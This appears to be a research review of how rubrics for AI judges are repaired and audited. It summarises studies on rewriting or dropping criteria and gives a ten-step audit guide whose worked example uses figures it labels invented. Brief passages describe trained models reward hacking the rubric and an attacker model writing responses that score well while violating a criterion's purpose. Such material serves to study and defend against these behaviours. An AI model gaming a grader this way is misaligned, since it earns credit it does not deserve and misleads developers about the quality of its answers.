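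The researchers then trained three models on rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but some leads were small. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.62% to 24.34%, while the next-best method reached 22.84%. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the rate from 39.95% to 42.43%, while the next-best method reached 42.15%. RubricArmor's advantage held after adjustments for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The study did not measure how often the trained models earned credit that a stronger judge would reject.

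RubricArmor also lets a response make up for failing one criterion by passing others. It weights criteria equally and accepts a repair once the flawed response fails at least one of them. With five criteria, that response can still score 0.8 and beat a sound answer that misses two minor points. RubricArmor's repairs favour separate, single-requirement criteria, whereas ProRubric combines criteria into groups. A developer could repair the criteria first and then group them, but neither study tested that combination.

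## Trials of rubric repair

If several judges disagree about a criterion, a developer can have a language model reword it and check whether the judges then agree. This requires no grading by hand, but it improves the scores only if judges who agree more with one another also agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether they do.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

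Han and Kim used three datasets that people had already graded: news summaries from SummEval, responses from HealthBench and chatbot replies from USR. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR rubrics into short clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria needed no splitting and brought the total to 75 clauses.

Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then graded a fifth of the texts pass or fail on each clause. For each quality in a rubric, such as coherence, the procedure selected the clauses on which the most pairs of judges disagreed, up to five clauses and never more than half of those for that quality. If three judges passed a text and two failed it, six of the ten pairs disagreed. Claude rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the texts that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the new clause included examples that the judges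 had unanimously passed or unanimously failed. The procedure used no human grades.

The judges graded the remaining texts with six versions of each rubric, which took 129,770 requests. These are the SummEval results for five of the versions:

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 |
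| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Split, disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Split, other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original rubric. Agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a gain of more than about 0.02 is unlikely.

The last row is the control, in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses under the same instructions. It tests whether alpha rose because the rubric was split up, examples were added or a capable model tidied the wording. The control shares all of these features and had more examples, yet its alpha was 0.074 lower, so agreement rose because the editor rewrote the disputed clauses in particular.

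However, the control clauses also had less disagreement to remove. The SummEval rubrics had only three or four clauses per quality, so the "random" control was mostly the less disputed half. The comparison shows that the choice of clauses matters, but not whether the judges' reasons helped the editor. Testing that would require rewriting the disputed clauses without showing the editor those reasons.

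On all three datasets, the control agreed with people slightly more than the targeted rewrite did, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

On the other two datasets, the procedure did not meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance, which required alpha to rise by at least 0.05 with a confidence interval above zero. Alpha rose by 0.027 on USR and fell by 0.012 on HealthBench. Agreement with people did not change significantly on either dataset.

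HealthBench was a weak test, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the graded items. The edits would have had to raise alpha by roughly 0.33 on those items to raise it by 0.05 overall.

Choosing clauses by disagreement can also miss a mistake that several judges share. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a check before the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that was only a follow-up question. Han and Kim say their procedure is meant to find this kind of ambiguity, but it did not select that criterion.

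### How judges can agree on the wrong reading

Suppose five judges disagree about what "suitably cautious" means, as the two pharmacists did in the earlier example. Three pass Response B because it mentions a risk, and two fail it because it doesn't tell the user to seek advice. The physicians whose grades serve as the standard agree with the two judges who fail it.

The judges' disagreement doesn't show which reading of the criterion the physicians had in mind. An editor that sees only the judges' verdicts and reasons might therefore choose the wrong one and rewrite the criterion as "mentions a risk of taking ibuprofen". All five judges would then pass Response B, but the number who match the physicians would drop from two to none. If the editor had chosen the other reading, all five would have matched.

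Some of these choices will be right and others wrong over many clauses, which could produce a result like the one on SummEval. Han and Kim may also have missed some of the benefit of clearer wording, because they compared the experts' scores with the average of all five judges, and averaging already cancels some individual misreadings. Clearer wording might help more when a developer relies on a single judge that interprets rubrics unusually.

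Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, so the rewritten clauses may have suited them unusually well.

### Examples, context and separate calls

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on school essays. Two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, scored essays from three assignments on four or five criteria each. In another test, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether chatbot responses had followed instructions.

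The judges first scored every criterion in one call, then each criterion in a separate call. In a third version, the separate calls also included three examples that people had scored and, for the essays, background from the human raters' guidelines. These are the values of Kendall's tau between judge and human scores, with the essay figures averaged over the criteria:

| Task and judge | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, with examples |
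|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Essay 1, Llama | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Essay 4, GPT-4o | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| Essay 4, Llama | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Essay 6, GPT-4o | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Essay 6, Llama | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Examples and background helped GPT-4o on all three essay assignments but did little for Llama. On the first assignment, they brought GPT-4o up to about the level Llama had reached without them, raising GPT-4o's average agreement with people by 0.086 but its agreement with Llama by only 0.017. The reverse happened on SummEval, where the judges agreed more with one another but not with people.

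On the instruction-following task, asking each question in a separate call made by far the biggest difference. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". The examples added almost nothing, probably because they came with different questions from the ones the judge had to answer. In the essay task, by contrast, the examples responded to the same assignment as the essay being graded.

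Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement with human raters, but their evidence is weak. It is mainly that GPT-4o did worse with the first assignment's complicated holistic rubric (0.437) than with most of the separate criteria. Llama, however, did better with the holistic rubric (0.576) than with any of the separate criteria. The holistic and separate scores also came from different human raters, and the study didn't test whether simplifying a rubric improved agreement.

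Disagreement among people limits what any of these edits can achieve. GPT-4o's overall scores for instruction-following had a tau of 0.792 with human scores when all three raters agreed, but only 0.220 when all three gave different scores.

### Short examples and long elaborations

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of added detail in criteria for research reports. Many of its expert-written criteria include a few examples in brackets, such as an acceptable study or policy. Deleting these examples lowered the judge's agreement with human experts by 1.2 to 3.6 points out of 100, measured by macro F1 (the average F1 over the possible verdicts). Having a language model expand the original criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. With yes-or-no verdicts, this brought F1 down to between 51 and 56 points, not far above what guessing would produce.

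Expanding the criteria also changed what they required, so the experiment doesn't show that longer criteria confuse judges. The model had instructions to aim for about 100 words, name more facts that a response should cover and "add any information that may be missing." Given "says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", it might add requirements to explain fluid retention and name the tablets affected. Response B would meet the original criterion but fail the expanded one, so a judge that applied the expanded criterion perfectly would disagree with an expert who had used the original.

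A rewrite that adds no requirements seems much less risky. When Han and Kim had Claude rewrite whole rubrics without adding concepts, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

The experts' short examples probably helped because they gave the judge information it lacked. The grading prompt describes them as correct but incomplete lists of answers, so they act as a partial answer key. Lin's exam experiment also suggests this, since removing the official answers hurt grading far more than removing the rest of the rubric.

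### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

A developer can also remove the criteria that judges can't apply consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all the judges agree on it. If they agree on $a$ of $n$ responses, the score is

$$\frac{a + 1}{n + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion with very little data from getting an extreme score. With ten responses, a criterion on which the judges agree nine times scores 0.83, and one on which they agree eight times scores 0.75. The strictest cut-off, 0.80, keeps the first and drops the second. The method needs at least three judges.

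On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, removing some criteria, chosen without human labels, raised kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. Removing a criterion doesn't correct any verdicts, so this isn't the kind of success that Han and Kim failed to find. Suppose the judges match people on 90 of 100 verdicts about accuracy and 60 of 100 about caution. Dropping caution raises agreement from 75% to 90% without changing any verdict about accuracy.

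Dropping criteria also narrows the rubric. The strictest cut-off kept only 286 of 624 criteria on one set of financial research tasks and 81 of 195 on another. If "suitably cautious" is among those dropped, the rubric no longer covers caution, and leaving a criterion out may do more harm than keeping a vague one.

Consistency among judges also poorly predicted whether they were right. On JudgmentBench, a criterion's consistency score correlated only weakly (0.127) with agreement between judges and people. The correlations were higher on the financial tasks, at 0.589 and 0.558, but the reference verdicts there came from another language model.

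Roy and colleagues used human preferences to choose which criteria to keep. Their system, PReMISE, first finds qualities that often differ between the responses people chose and the ones they rejected. Length may differ in many pairs, for example, even if people choose the longer response only half the time. The repair then keeps a criterion only if the chosen response usually scores higher on it.

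The selected criteria helped judges predict people's choices in new pairs from the same four datasets, raising average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Rubrics from five rival methods scored between 67.5% and 68.7%, so the repair mostly brought PReMISE level with them. The smallest of the three judges was less accurate with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

As accuracy rose, agreement among judges fell, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499. The two measures were also unconnected among the rival rubrics, where the one with the highest accuracy, 68.7%, had the lowest alpha, 0.319. A developer who chose among these rubrics by agreement would have rejected the most accurate one.

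Roy and colleagues also tested a repair that rewrites criteria to close loopholes, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward. An attacker model wrote responses meant to score well while violating a criterion's purpose. Another language model judged that 46.4% of these responses succeeded before the repair and 36.0% after it. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed almost the same, at 64.9%, but ordinary preference pairs may contain few deliberate exploits, so this measure could miss the repair's benefit. A developer who trains a model on the scores may care more about closing loopholes than about a small gain in accuracy.

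### Leaving the rubric alone

Sometimes the original rubric works best. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways to apply a rubric. They used expert-graded essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The judges were older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The five methods were:

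- giving the judge the original rubric in one call
- having a model rewrite the rubric first
- checking a list of required items one at a time
- splitting the rubric into a weighted tree of smaller criteria
- using a program to search for a better prompt

Giving the judge the original rubric in one call was the most accurate method overall. The list of items sometimes helped smaller judges or suited long lists, while the other three methods generally did worse. The report's headline reduction in average error of 9 to 25 percentage points comes from comparing the judges with weaker models that used the same kind of single-rubric prompt. It therefore mainly reflects the choice of judge and does not measure the single call's advantage over the other methods.

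The prompt search and the weights for the smaller criteria relied on artificial examples. One model wrote responses intended to earn particular scores, another checked the scores, and an expert corrected obvious mistakes. Dev and colleagues found that the prompt search often overfitted these examples. A prompt can become very good at grading artificial responses without getting better at grading real ones.

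A detailed rubric may also add little to what a judge already assumes. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that are now old, giving them either the name of a criterion or its full description with score anchors. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.468 with the name alone and 0.469 with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B's correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3's fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

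The benefit also depended on the task. Averaged over the judges, the full rubric raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories, where some of the criteria were unusual, but only from 0.369 to 0.376 on SummEval. Judges already interpret "fluent" and "coherent" fairly well in news summaries, so it may be hard to show on SummEval that better wording brings their scores closer to people's. Han and Kim's SummEval result may therefore not hold for a rubric with specialised requirements.

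### Do human labels explain the differences?

Sorting the trials by what guided the change gives a partial pattern:

| Change | Guide | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting disputed clauses (Han and Kim) | Judges' disagreement | No detectable change |
| Dropping inconsistent criteria (Chen and colleagues) | Judges' disagreement | Higher, on fewer criteria |
| Expanding criteria by machine (Sharma and colleagues) | A model's own additions | Much lower |
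| Searching for a better prompt (Dev and colleagues) | Artificial examples, checked by an expert | Generally lower than with the original rubric |
| Including short examples (Sharma and colleagues) | Experts' knowledge | Slightly higher |
| Adding scored essays and background (Huynh and colleagues) | Human scores and guidelines | Higher for GPT-4o, mixed for Llama |
| Selecting criteria (Roy and colleagues) | Human preferences | Higher |
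| Closing loopholes (Roy and colleagues) | Human preferences and deliberate exploits | Almost unchanged |

Changes based on human judgements or expert knowledge did better overall, but human labels did not guarantee an improvement and were not always needed. Scored examples did almost nothing for instruction-following, where separate calls helped a great deal without any labels. Averaging scores over both directions of a scale also usually brought judges' scores closer to people's, mainly by reducing noise. RubricArmor, in which a language model found and closed loopholes, got better at picking the preferred response.

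The kind of fault seems to matter more. If a rubric fails to check for factual errors, a capable model can often add the check, because it can recognise the errors itself. If "cautious" has two reasonable meanings, a model can make the wording precise but can't know which meaning the physicians intended. A few of their verdicts, or the instructions they followed, could show which one they meant.

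These trials also differ in their judges, tasks and measures, and none of them ran the same repair with and without human labels. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. To test this, researchers could have an editor rewrite the same disputed clauses twice, once with expert verdicts and once without. They could then compare the scores each version produces on new texts with experts' scores.

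## How to audit a rubric

A developer who knows what is wrong with a rubric can choose a suitable repair. Below is a ten-step audit for finding faults, starting with the steps that require no grading.

The worked example is the health rubric from the first section, which has five criteria (accurate, 4 points; complete, 2; suitably cautious, 2; clear, 1; concise, 1) and a cut-off of 0.7. Suppose its developer wants to use it to screen a chatbot's answers, and then to build preference pairs and train a model. Each call to the judge covers one criterion, so grading 200 responses takes 1,000 calls. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* gives costs of about $0.001 per evaluation for a cheap judge and $0.015 for an expensive one, so the 1,000 calls would cost about $1 to $15.

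**Every figure about this developer's audit, here and below, is invented.**

| Step | Extra cost (invented) | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rubric | 6 hours | Evidence that reading finds defects, less that they change scores |
| Declare weights, vetoes and ties | 1 hour | Arithmetic and one experiment |
| Repeat, paraphrase, reverse | 3,000 calls | Controlled experiments |
| Plant good and bad responses | 600 calls, 8 hours | Tests of judges on known failures |
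| Check correlations | None | Mixed evidence |
| Compare with human labels | 1,000 calls, 20 hours | Strong evidence |
| Vary the cut-off | None | Arithmetic and published results |
| Relabel preference pairs | 6,000 calls | Mostly good sense |
| Check during training | 7,000 calls | Evidence from a few training runs |
| Freeze and publish | 4 hours | Good sense |

The calls would cost between $18 and $264 at Soumik's prices, so people's time is the main expense.

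### Read the rubric and the judge's prompt

Two reviewers should read the rubric separately before comparing their findings, since even the trained experts behind RIFT often disagreed about defects. They can use RIFT's eight defects as a checklist. Syracuse University's *Evaluating Rubrics* reproduces Stevens and Levi's shorter checklist for teachers, which covers whether the dimensions are clear and distinct from one another.

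The reviewers also need to read the judge's prompt, which may change what a criterion means. The default prompt in Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit, lets a response meet a criterion by implication, through context or tone. Under that rule, a response that says "be careful with ibuprofen" might get credit for telling the user to ask a pharmacist. Giving credit for implied content was one of the three common grading mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs.

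In the example, both reviewers flag "complete" and "suitably cautious" as subjective. They change the first to "covers the main points a patient needs" and the second to "tells the user when or where to get medical advice". They disagree about "accurate". One calls it ungrounded because the judge has no list of facts to check against, and the other thinks a strong judge knows enough medicine without one. They can't settle this by reading the rubric, so they leave the criterion unchanged until they have tested it.

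### Declare weights, vetoes and ties

Next, the developer works out which responses the scoring rule would favour. With a cut-off of 0.7, every inaccurate response fails, because even one that meets all the other criteria scores only 0.6. A response with no safety advice can score 0.8 and pass. Preference pairs have no cut-off, so the inaccurate response that scores 0.6 would beat one that is accurate and clear but fails every other criterion, which scores 0.5.

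The developer decides that an inaccurate response scores zero and that tied pairs stay out of the training data. A response without safety advice may still pass, because some questions don't call for any. The developer also writes down how to handle unreadable output and "cannot assess" verdicts.

This step finds trade-offs that the rubric leaves to the judge or the software, but it can't show whether users would agree with the chosen priorities. Judges seem to follow stated rules for priorities. In Pan and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1-sol stopped naming winners in undecided conflicts when its prompt stated the rule.

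### Repeat, paraphrase and reverse

The developer now grades the same 200 responses again with nothing changed, to get a baseline for random variation. A third run uses a paraphrase that both reviewers accept as equivalent. Because the rubric is a checklist, the fourth run negates each criterion ("does not tell the user when or where to get medical advice"). Every response should meet exactly one of the two versions of each criterion. With a rating scale, the developer would instead swap the numbers and keep the descriptions.

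If the judge will see the whole rubric in one call, a further run should test it that way. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe a response that recommended melatonin for a ten-year-old without suggesting a visit to a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the entire OpenAI model spec, which contains the rule. For every model they tested, such inconsistencies grew with the number of rules, and nearly all made the judge more lenient. So a developer who tests criteria separately and then combines them to save money may end up with a more lenient judge than the one they tested. Separate calls aren't always more accurate, though, since one call with the original rubric usually worked best in the RAND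 trials.

Running a judge repeatedly on the same item doesn't reveal mistakes that it makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, concludes that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions. *The Stability Trap* (2026) adds that a judge can repeat a verdict while giving inconsistent reasons for it, so comparing a few explanations is also worthwhile.

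### Plant good and bad responses

To find a judge's consistent mistakes, the developer needs responses whose correct verdicts are known, and these must include some that should fail. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, the 14 models tested accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. On a test set that is 90% valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with the labels 89% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.25.

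Rao and Callison-Burch found a milder version of this problem. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels for factual accuracy on 87 of 100 chatbot conversations. It passed 70 of the 72 accurate responses, but also 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones. It identified two of the 14 responses labelled too verbose.

In the example, a pharmacist writes 20 good responses and damages each in five ways, one per criterion. The judge grades all 120. These are the invented results of this step and the previous one:

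| Criterion | Changed on repeat | Changed on paraphrase | Wrong on reversal | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 6% | 7% | 11 of 20 |
| Clear | 4% | 6% | 6% | 17 of 20 |
| Complete | 6% | 17% | 9% | 15 of 20 |
| Concise | 3% | 4% | 4% | 5 of 20 |
| Suitably cautious | 3% | 4% | 13% | 18 of 20 |

The judge's verdicts vary least on "concise", but it also misses the most faults there, so it is consistently too lenient about length. "Complete" is the only criterion where paraphrasing the wording changes the verdicts much more than rerunning the judge does, which suggests that "main points" is still vague. The judge applies the caution criterion well when it is worded positively but has trouble with the negated version, so the developer keeps the positive wording.

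The accuracy result settles the reviewers' argument. The pharmacist writes a short fact sheet for each question and marks the essential facts. A response now counts as "accurate" if nothing in it contradicts the sheet, and "complete" if it includes every essential fact. With the sheets, the judge catches 18 of the 20 planted inaccuracies. A program, instead of the judge, now checks whether a response is "concise" by applying a word limit, though it can't detect repetition in a short answer.

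Twenty planted faults per criterion is a small sample, so detecting 18 of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 70% to 97%. Planted faults are also probably more obvious than natural ones.

Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, used planted failures to check that evaluators revised to reduce false alarms could still detect bad outputs. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, had 21 automated evaluators whose flags were almost all mistaken. The company softened the rubrics, chose a judge for each evaluator and flagged an output only when it failed every repeated run. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a set of planted, egregious failures. Because the company made all three changes, the result doesn't show how much the softer rubrics contributed. The test also doesn't show whether softening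 the rubrics made the evaluators miss subtler failures.

### Check correlations between criteria

This step needs only the verdicts already collected. If two criteria nearly always get the same verdict, the rubric may be counting one quality twice. But the criteria may also measure different qualities that good responses tend to share, which is a possible explanation for Feuer and colleagues' results too.

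A missing correlation can mislead too, because scores on some criteria hardly vary. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. One judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets.

In the example, the scores for "complete" and "suitably cautious" have a correlation of 0.61. The reviewers reread the fact sheets and find that 70 of the 200 list "when to see a doctor" as an essential fact. On those questions, both criteria penalize a response that omits this advice, so it loses four points out of ten instead of two. The reviewers remove the advice from the fact sheets. Comparing the judge with pharmacists would not have exposed this fault, because pharmacists applying the same criteria would also have counted the advice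 twice.

### Compare with human labels

Human graders should come from the field where the rubric will be used, and they should not see the judge's scores. For example, two pharmacists each grade 200 new responses that were not used to revise the rubric, spending about three minutes on each, and record their verdicts separately before resolving any disagreements. The Decoder reports that AI researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item and keep only the majority verdict, which hides how much the raters disagreed.

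The judge and the pharmacists agree on 160 of the 200 pass-or-fail decisions, or 80%. For a share $p$ of $n$ responses, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 200$, the margin is 0.055, so the true agreement is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 responses. The formula assumes independent responses, so the real margin is wider if the 200 responses answer only 20 different questions.

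The pharmacists passed 140 responses and failed 60. The judge caught 32 of those 60 failures, or 53%. The margin of error is 13 points because the rate is based on only 60 responses. Kappa between the judge and the pharmacists was 0.48. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found the same kind of gap between raw agreement and kappa, which was 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench.

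A sample of 200 responses is often too small to compare two versions of a rubric. Suppose a rewrite fixes 20 of the judge's verdicts and spoils 12, which raises agreement from 80% to 84%. The margin of error on that four-point gain is about 5.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. If the developer mainly wants to know how many bad answers the judge passes, it makes sense to add responses that are likely to fail and report their results separately.

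Labels can be used to detect mistakes that judges share, which can't be found by comparing the judges with each other. Problems that the graders overlook will still be missed, and labels for one kind of request provide little evidence about other kinds, as Ding, Pang and colleagues' work on rubric edits showed.

### Vary the cut-off

With human labels in hand, the developer can try other cut-offs at no cost:

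| Cut-off (invented results) | Judge passes | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 172 | 38 | 6 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 156 | 28 | 12 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 130 | 14 | 24 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 98 | 6 | 48 | 73% |

Agreement is almost the same at cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.8, but moving to 0.8 halves the number of bad answers that pass. For health advice, that probably justifies failing 12 more good answers. Results on new responses will probably be slightly worse, because the developer chose the cut-off using these 200.

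A cut-off is also specific to the judge it was set for. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol gave full marks for correctness to 28.7% of responses, while Gemma-4-31B gave them to 83.6% of the same responses. A rule requiring full marks would therefore pass nearly three times as many responses with Gemma as with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the cut-off needs to be rechecked when the judge changes.

### Relabel a sample of preference pairs

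The developer relabels 300 pairs that have a winner, using a second rubric that an informed colleague could have written for the same purpose. In this case, a different pharmacist writes it from the same clinical guidelines. The preferred response changes in 42 pairs, or 14%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Switching to the alternative rubric changes 14% of the labels, and rerunning the original changes 4%, so about ten percentage points seem to come from the choice of rubric. If the alternative differs only in its weights, the developer can apply those weights to the stored verdicts. This requires no new calls to the judge, so there is no random variation to subtract.

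The share of pairs that flip under the alternative rubric shows how far the training data depend on decisions that could reasonably have gone the other way. It doesn't include pairs that both rubrics get wrong, and it depends on which alternative is used, since a near copy of the original will flip almost no pairs. There is reason to expect large shares, because in UltraFeedback, switching between GPT-4's two sets of scores changed the chosen response for about half of the instructions. The evidence doesn't settle whether to discard the flipped pairs, have people judge them or keep them. Reporting the share at least lets other users of the data see how much the labels depend on one rubric.

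### Check during training

Before training, the developer sets aside 100 prompts. At ten points during the run, the training judge and a second judge score the same new responses with the rubric. The second judge also compares each response with the original model's, in both orders, without the rubric.

Both judges need to score the same responses, which they did not do in Rao and Callison-Burch's check. Their training run still shows that separate prompts are useful even with only one judge. The score on those prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run.

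In the example, the two judges' scores rise together until step 100. By step 200 the training judge's average has risen from 0.74 to 0.86, while the second judge's has levelled off at 0.77. Without the rubric, the second judge prefers the trained model to the original in 61% of comparisons at step 100 but only 44% at step 200. The developer goes back to the version from step 100 and reads the later responses to see what changed.

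The second judge should make different mistakes from the first. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Even so, two judges can miss the same problem, and a judge without a rubric still favours some qualities over others, as Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison showed. A small blind comparison by likely users would help settle disagreements between the two kinds of score.

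### Freeze the rubric without freezing it too early

Results are comparable only if the rubric stays the same, but people often discover what they want from a response by reading responses. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) and concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some responses.

In the example, too, the pharmacists notice while grading that some responses send people with mild headaches to hospital. The rubric rewards advice to seek help but has no criterion for needless alarm.

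If the developer finds a problem during grading that version 1 of the rubric doesn't cover, it is better to finish grading with version 1 and report its results before writing version 2 with a new criterion. The developer then regrades the earlier responses with version 2 so that scores remain comparable, and tests it on responses that nobody used to write it. The developer should not ignore the problem to protect the test, or report version 1's agreement figure as if it applied to version 2. Reading a few dozen varied responses before writing version 1 makes a missing criterion less likely, but can't rule it out.

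With each version, the developer should publish:

- the rubric, fact sheets, judge prompt, weights, cut-off and rules for ties and unreadable output
- the exact judge and its settings
- the verdicts for each criterion, with agreement figures, margins of error and the number of human graders
- the share of preference pairs that flipped, and the rubric used for that comparison

A saved settings file may not be enough to repeat a grading run exactly. The Autorubric toolkit stores selected settings and the random seed, but not every prompt, model or grading option, so an auditor also needs the code and inputs. Rao and Callison-Burch list the software versions they used for their main results and warn that the toolkit's prompts and defaults have changed since.

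Publishing a rubric also lets other developers train models to satisfy it, which makes high scores less meaningful. Keeping some test questions and their fact sheets private reduces that risk.

### What published methods cover

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's three-part method for auditing judges. Teams first have the judge score the same output several times to measure its stability. They then compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance agreement. Finally, they use a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two models.

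These correspond to three of the steps above, and all are worthwhile. According to the guidance, large swings between runs are a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, but a weak judge can produce them even with a clear rubric. The guidance also suggests that consensus between models can reveal deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. That can work when only one judge changes, but it will miss a fault that affects both. Lagonsin's account doesn't mention checking the rubric's weights or cut-off.

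Autorubric can do parts of an audit. It combines the verdicts of several judges and calculates their agreement with human labels, with margins of error. Rao and Callison-Burch advise choosing an agreement measure that suits the type of criterion, such as a weighted kappa for ordered levels, and sending cases with low agreement to people. The version they document doesn't check whether a criterion measures only one thing, and they call assessing rubric quality an open problem.

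Their tests also give little support for adding judges by default. A majority vote among three different models matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, while Gemini alone matched them 60.4%. Repeated votes by Gemini added at most 1.1 points. Each setup was run only once, so small differences may be random.

DeShong and colleagues' screening for the dental coach gives the most explicit rules for acting on results. It has six stages: define the measures, look for unusable scores, compare local judges with two commercial ones, test for favouritism, check whether the choice of model depends on the judge, and compare with experts. In the second stage, one judge had 137 missing scores and another gave 671 scores that were not on the permitted scale. The 137 scores were still missing after those items were rerun.

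The screening also benefited from accidental failures. One coaching model ran past its length limit on 35 responses, most of which ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four judges gave these responses much lower relevance scores than normal ones, but Granite-4.2-30B's average was only slightly lower, at 0.979 compared with 0.992.

The third stage is fairly easy to pass. A local judge passes on a measure if its correlation with the commercial judges is not detectably different from their correlation with each other. For safety, the commercial judges' correlation with each other was only 0.339, and a smaller sample would make a real difference harder to detect. A judge moves forward if it passes on at least four of seven measures, so Gemma-4-31B moved forward despite failing on correctness. A judge for a health coach should probably have been required to pass on correctness.

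For the last stage, DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge only if it agrees with dental experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. However, no expert has graded the responses yet.
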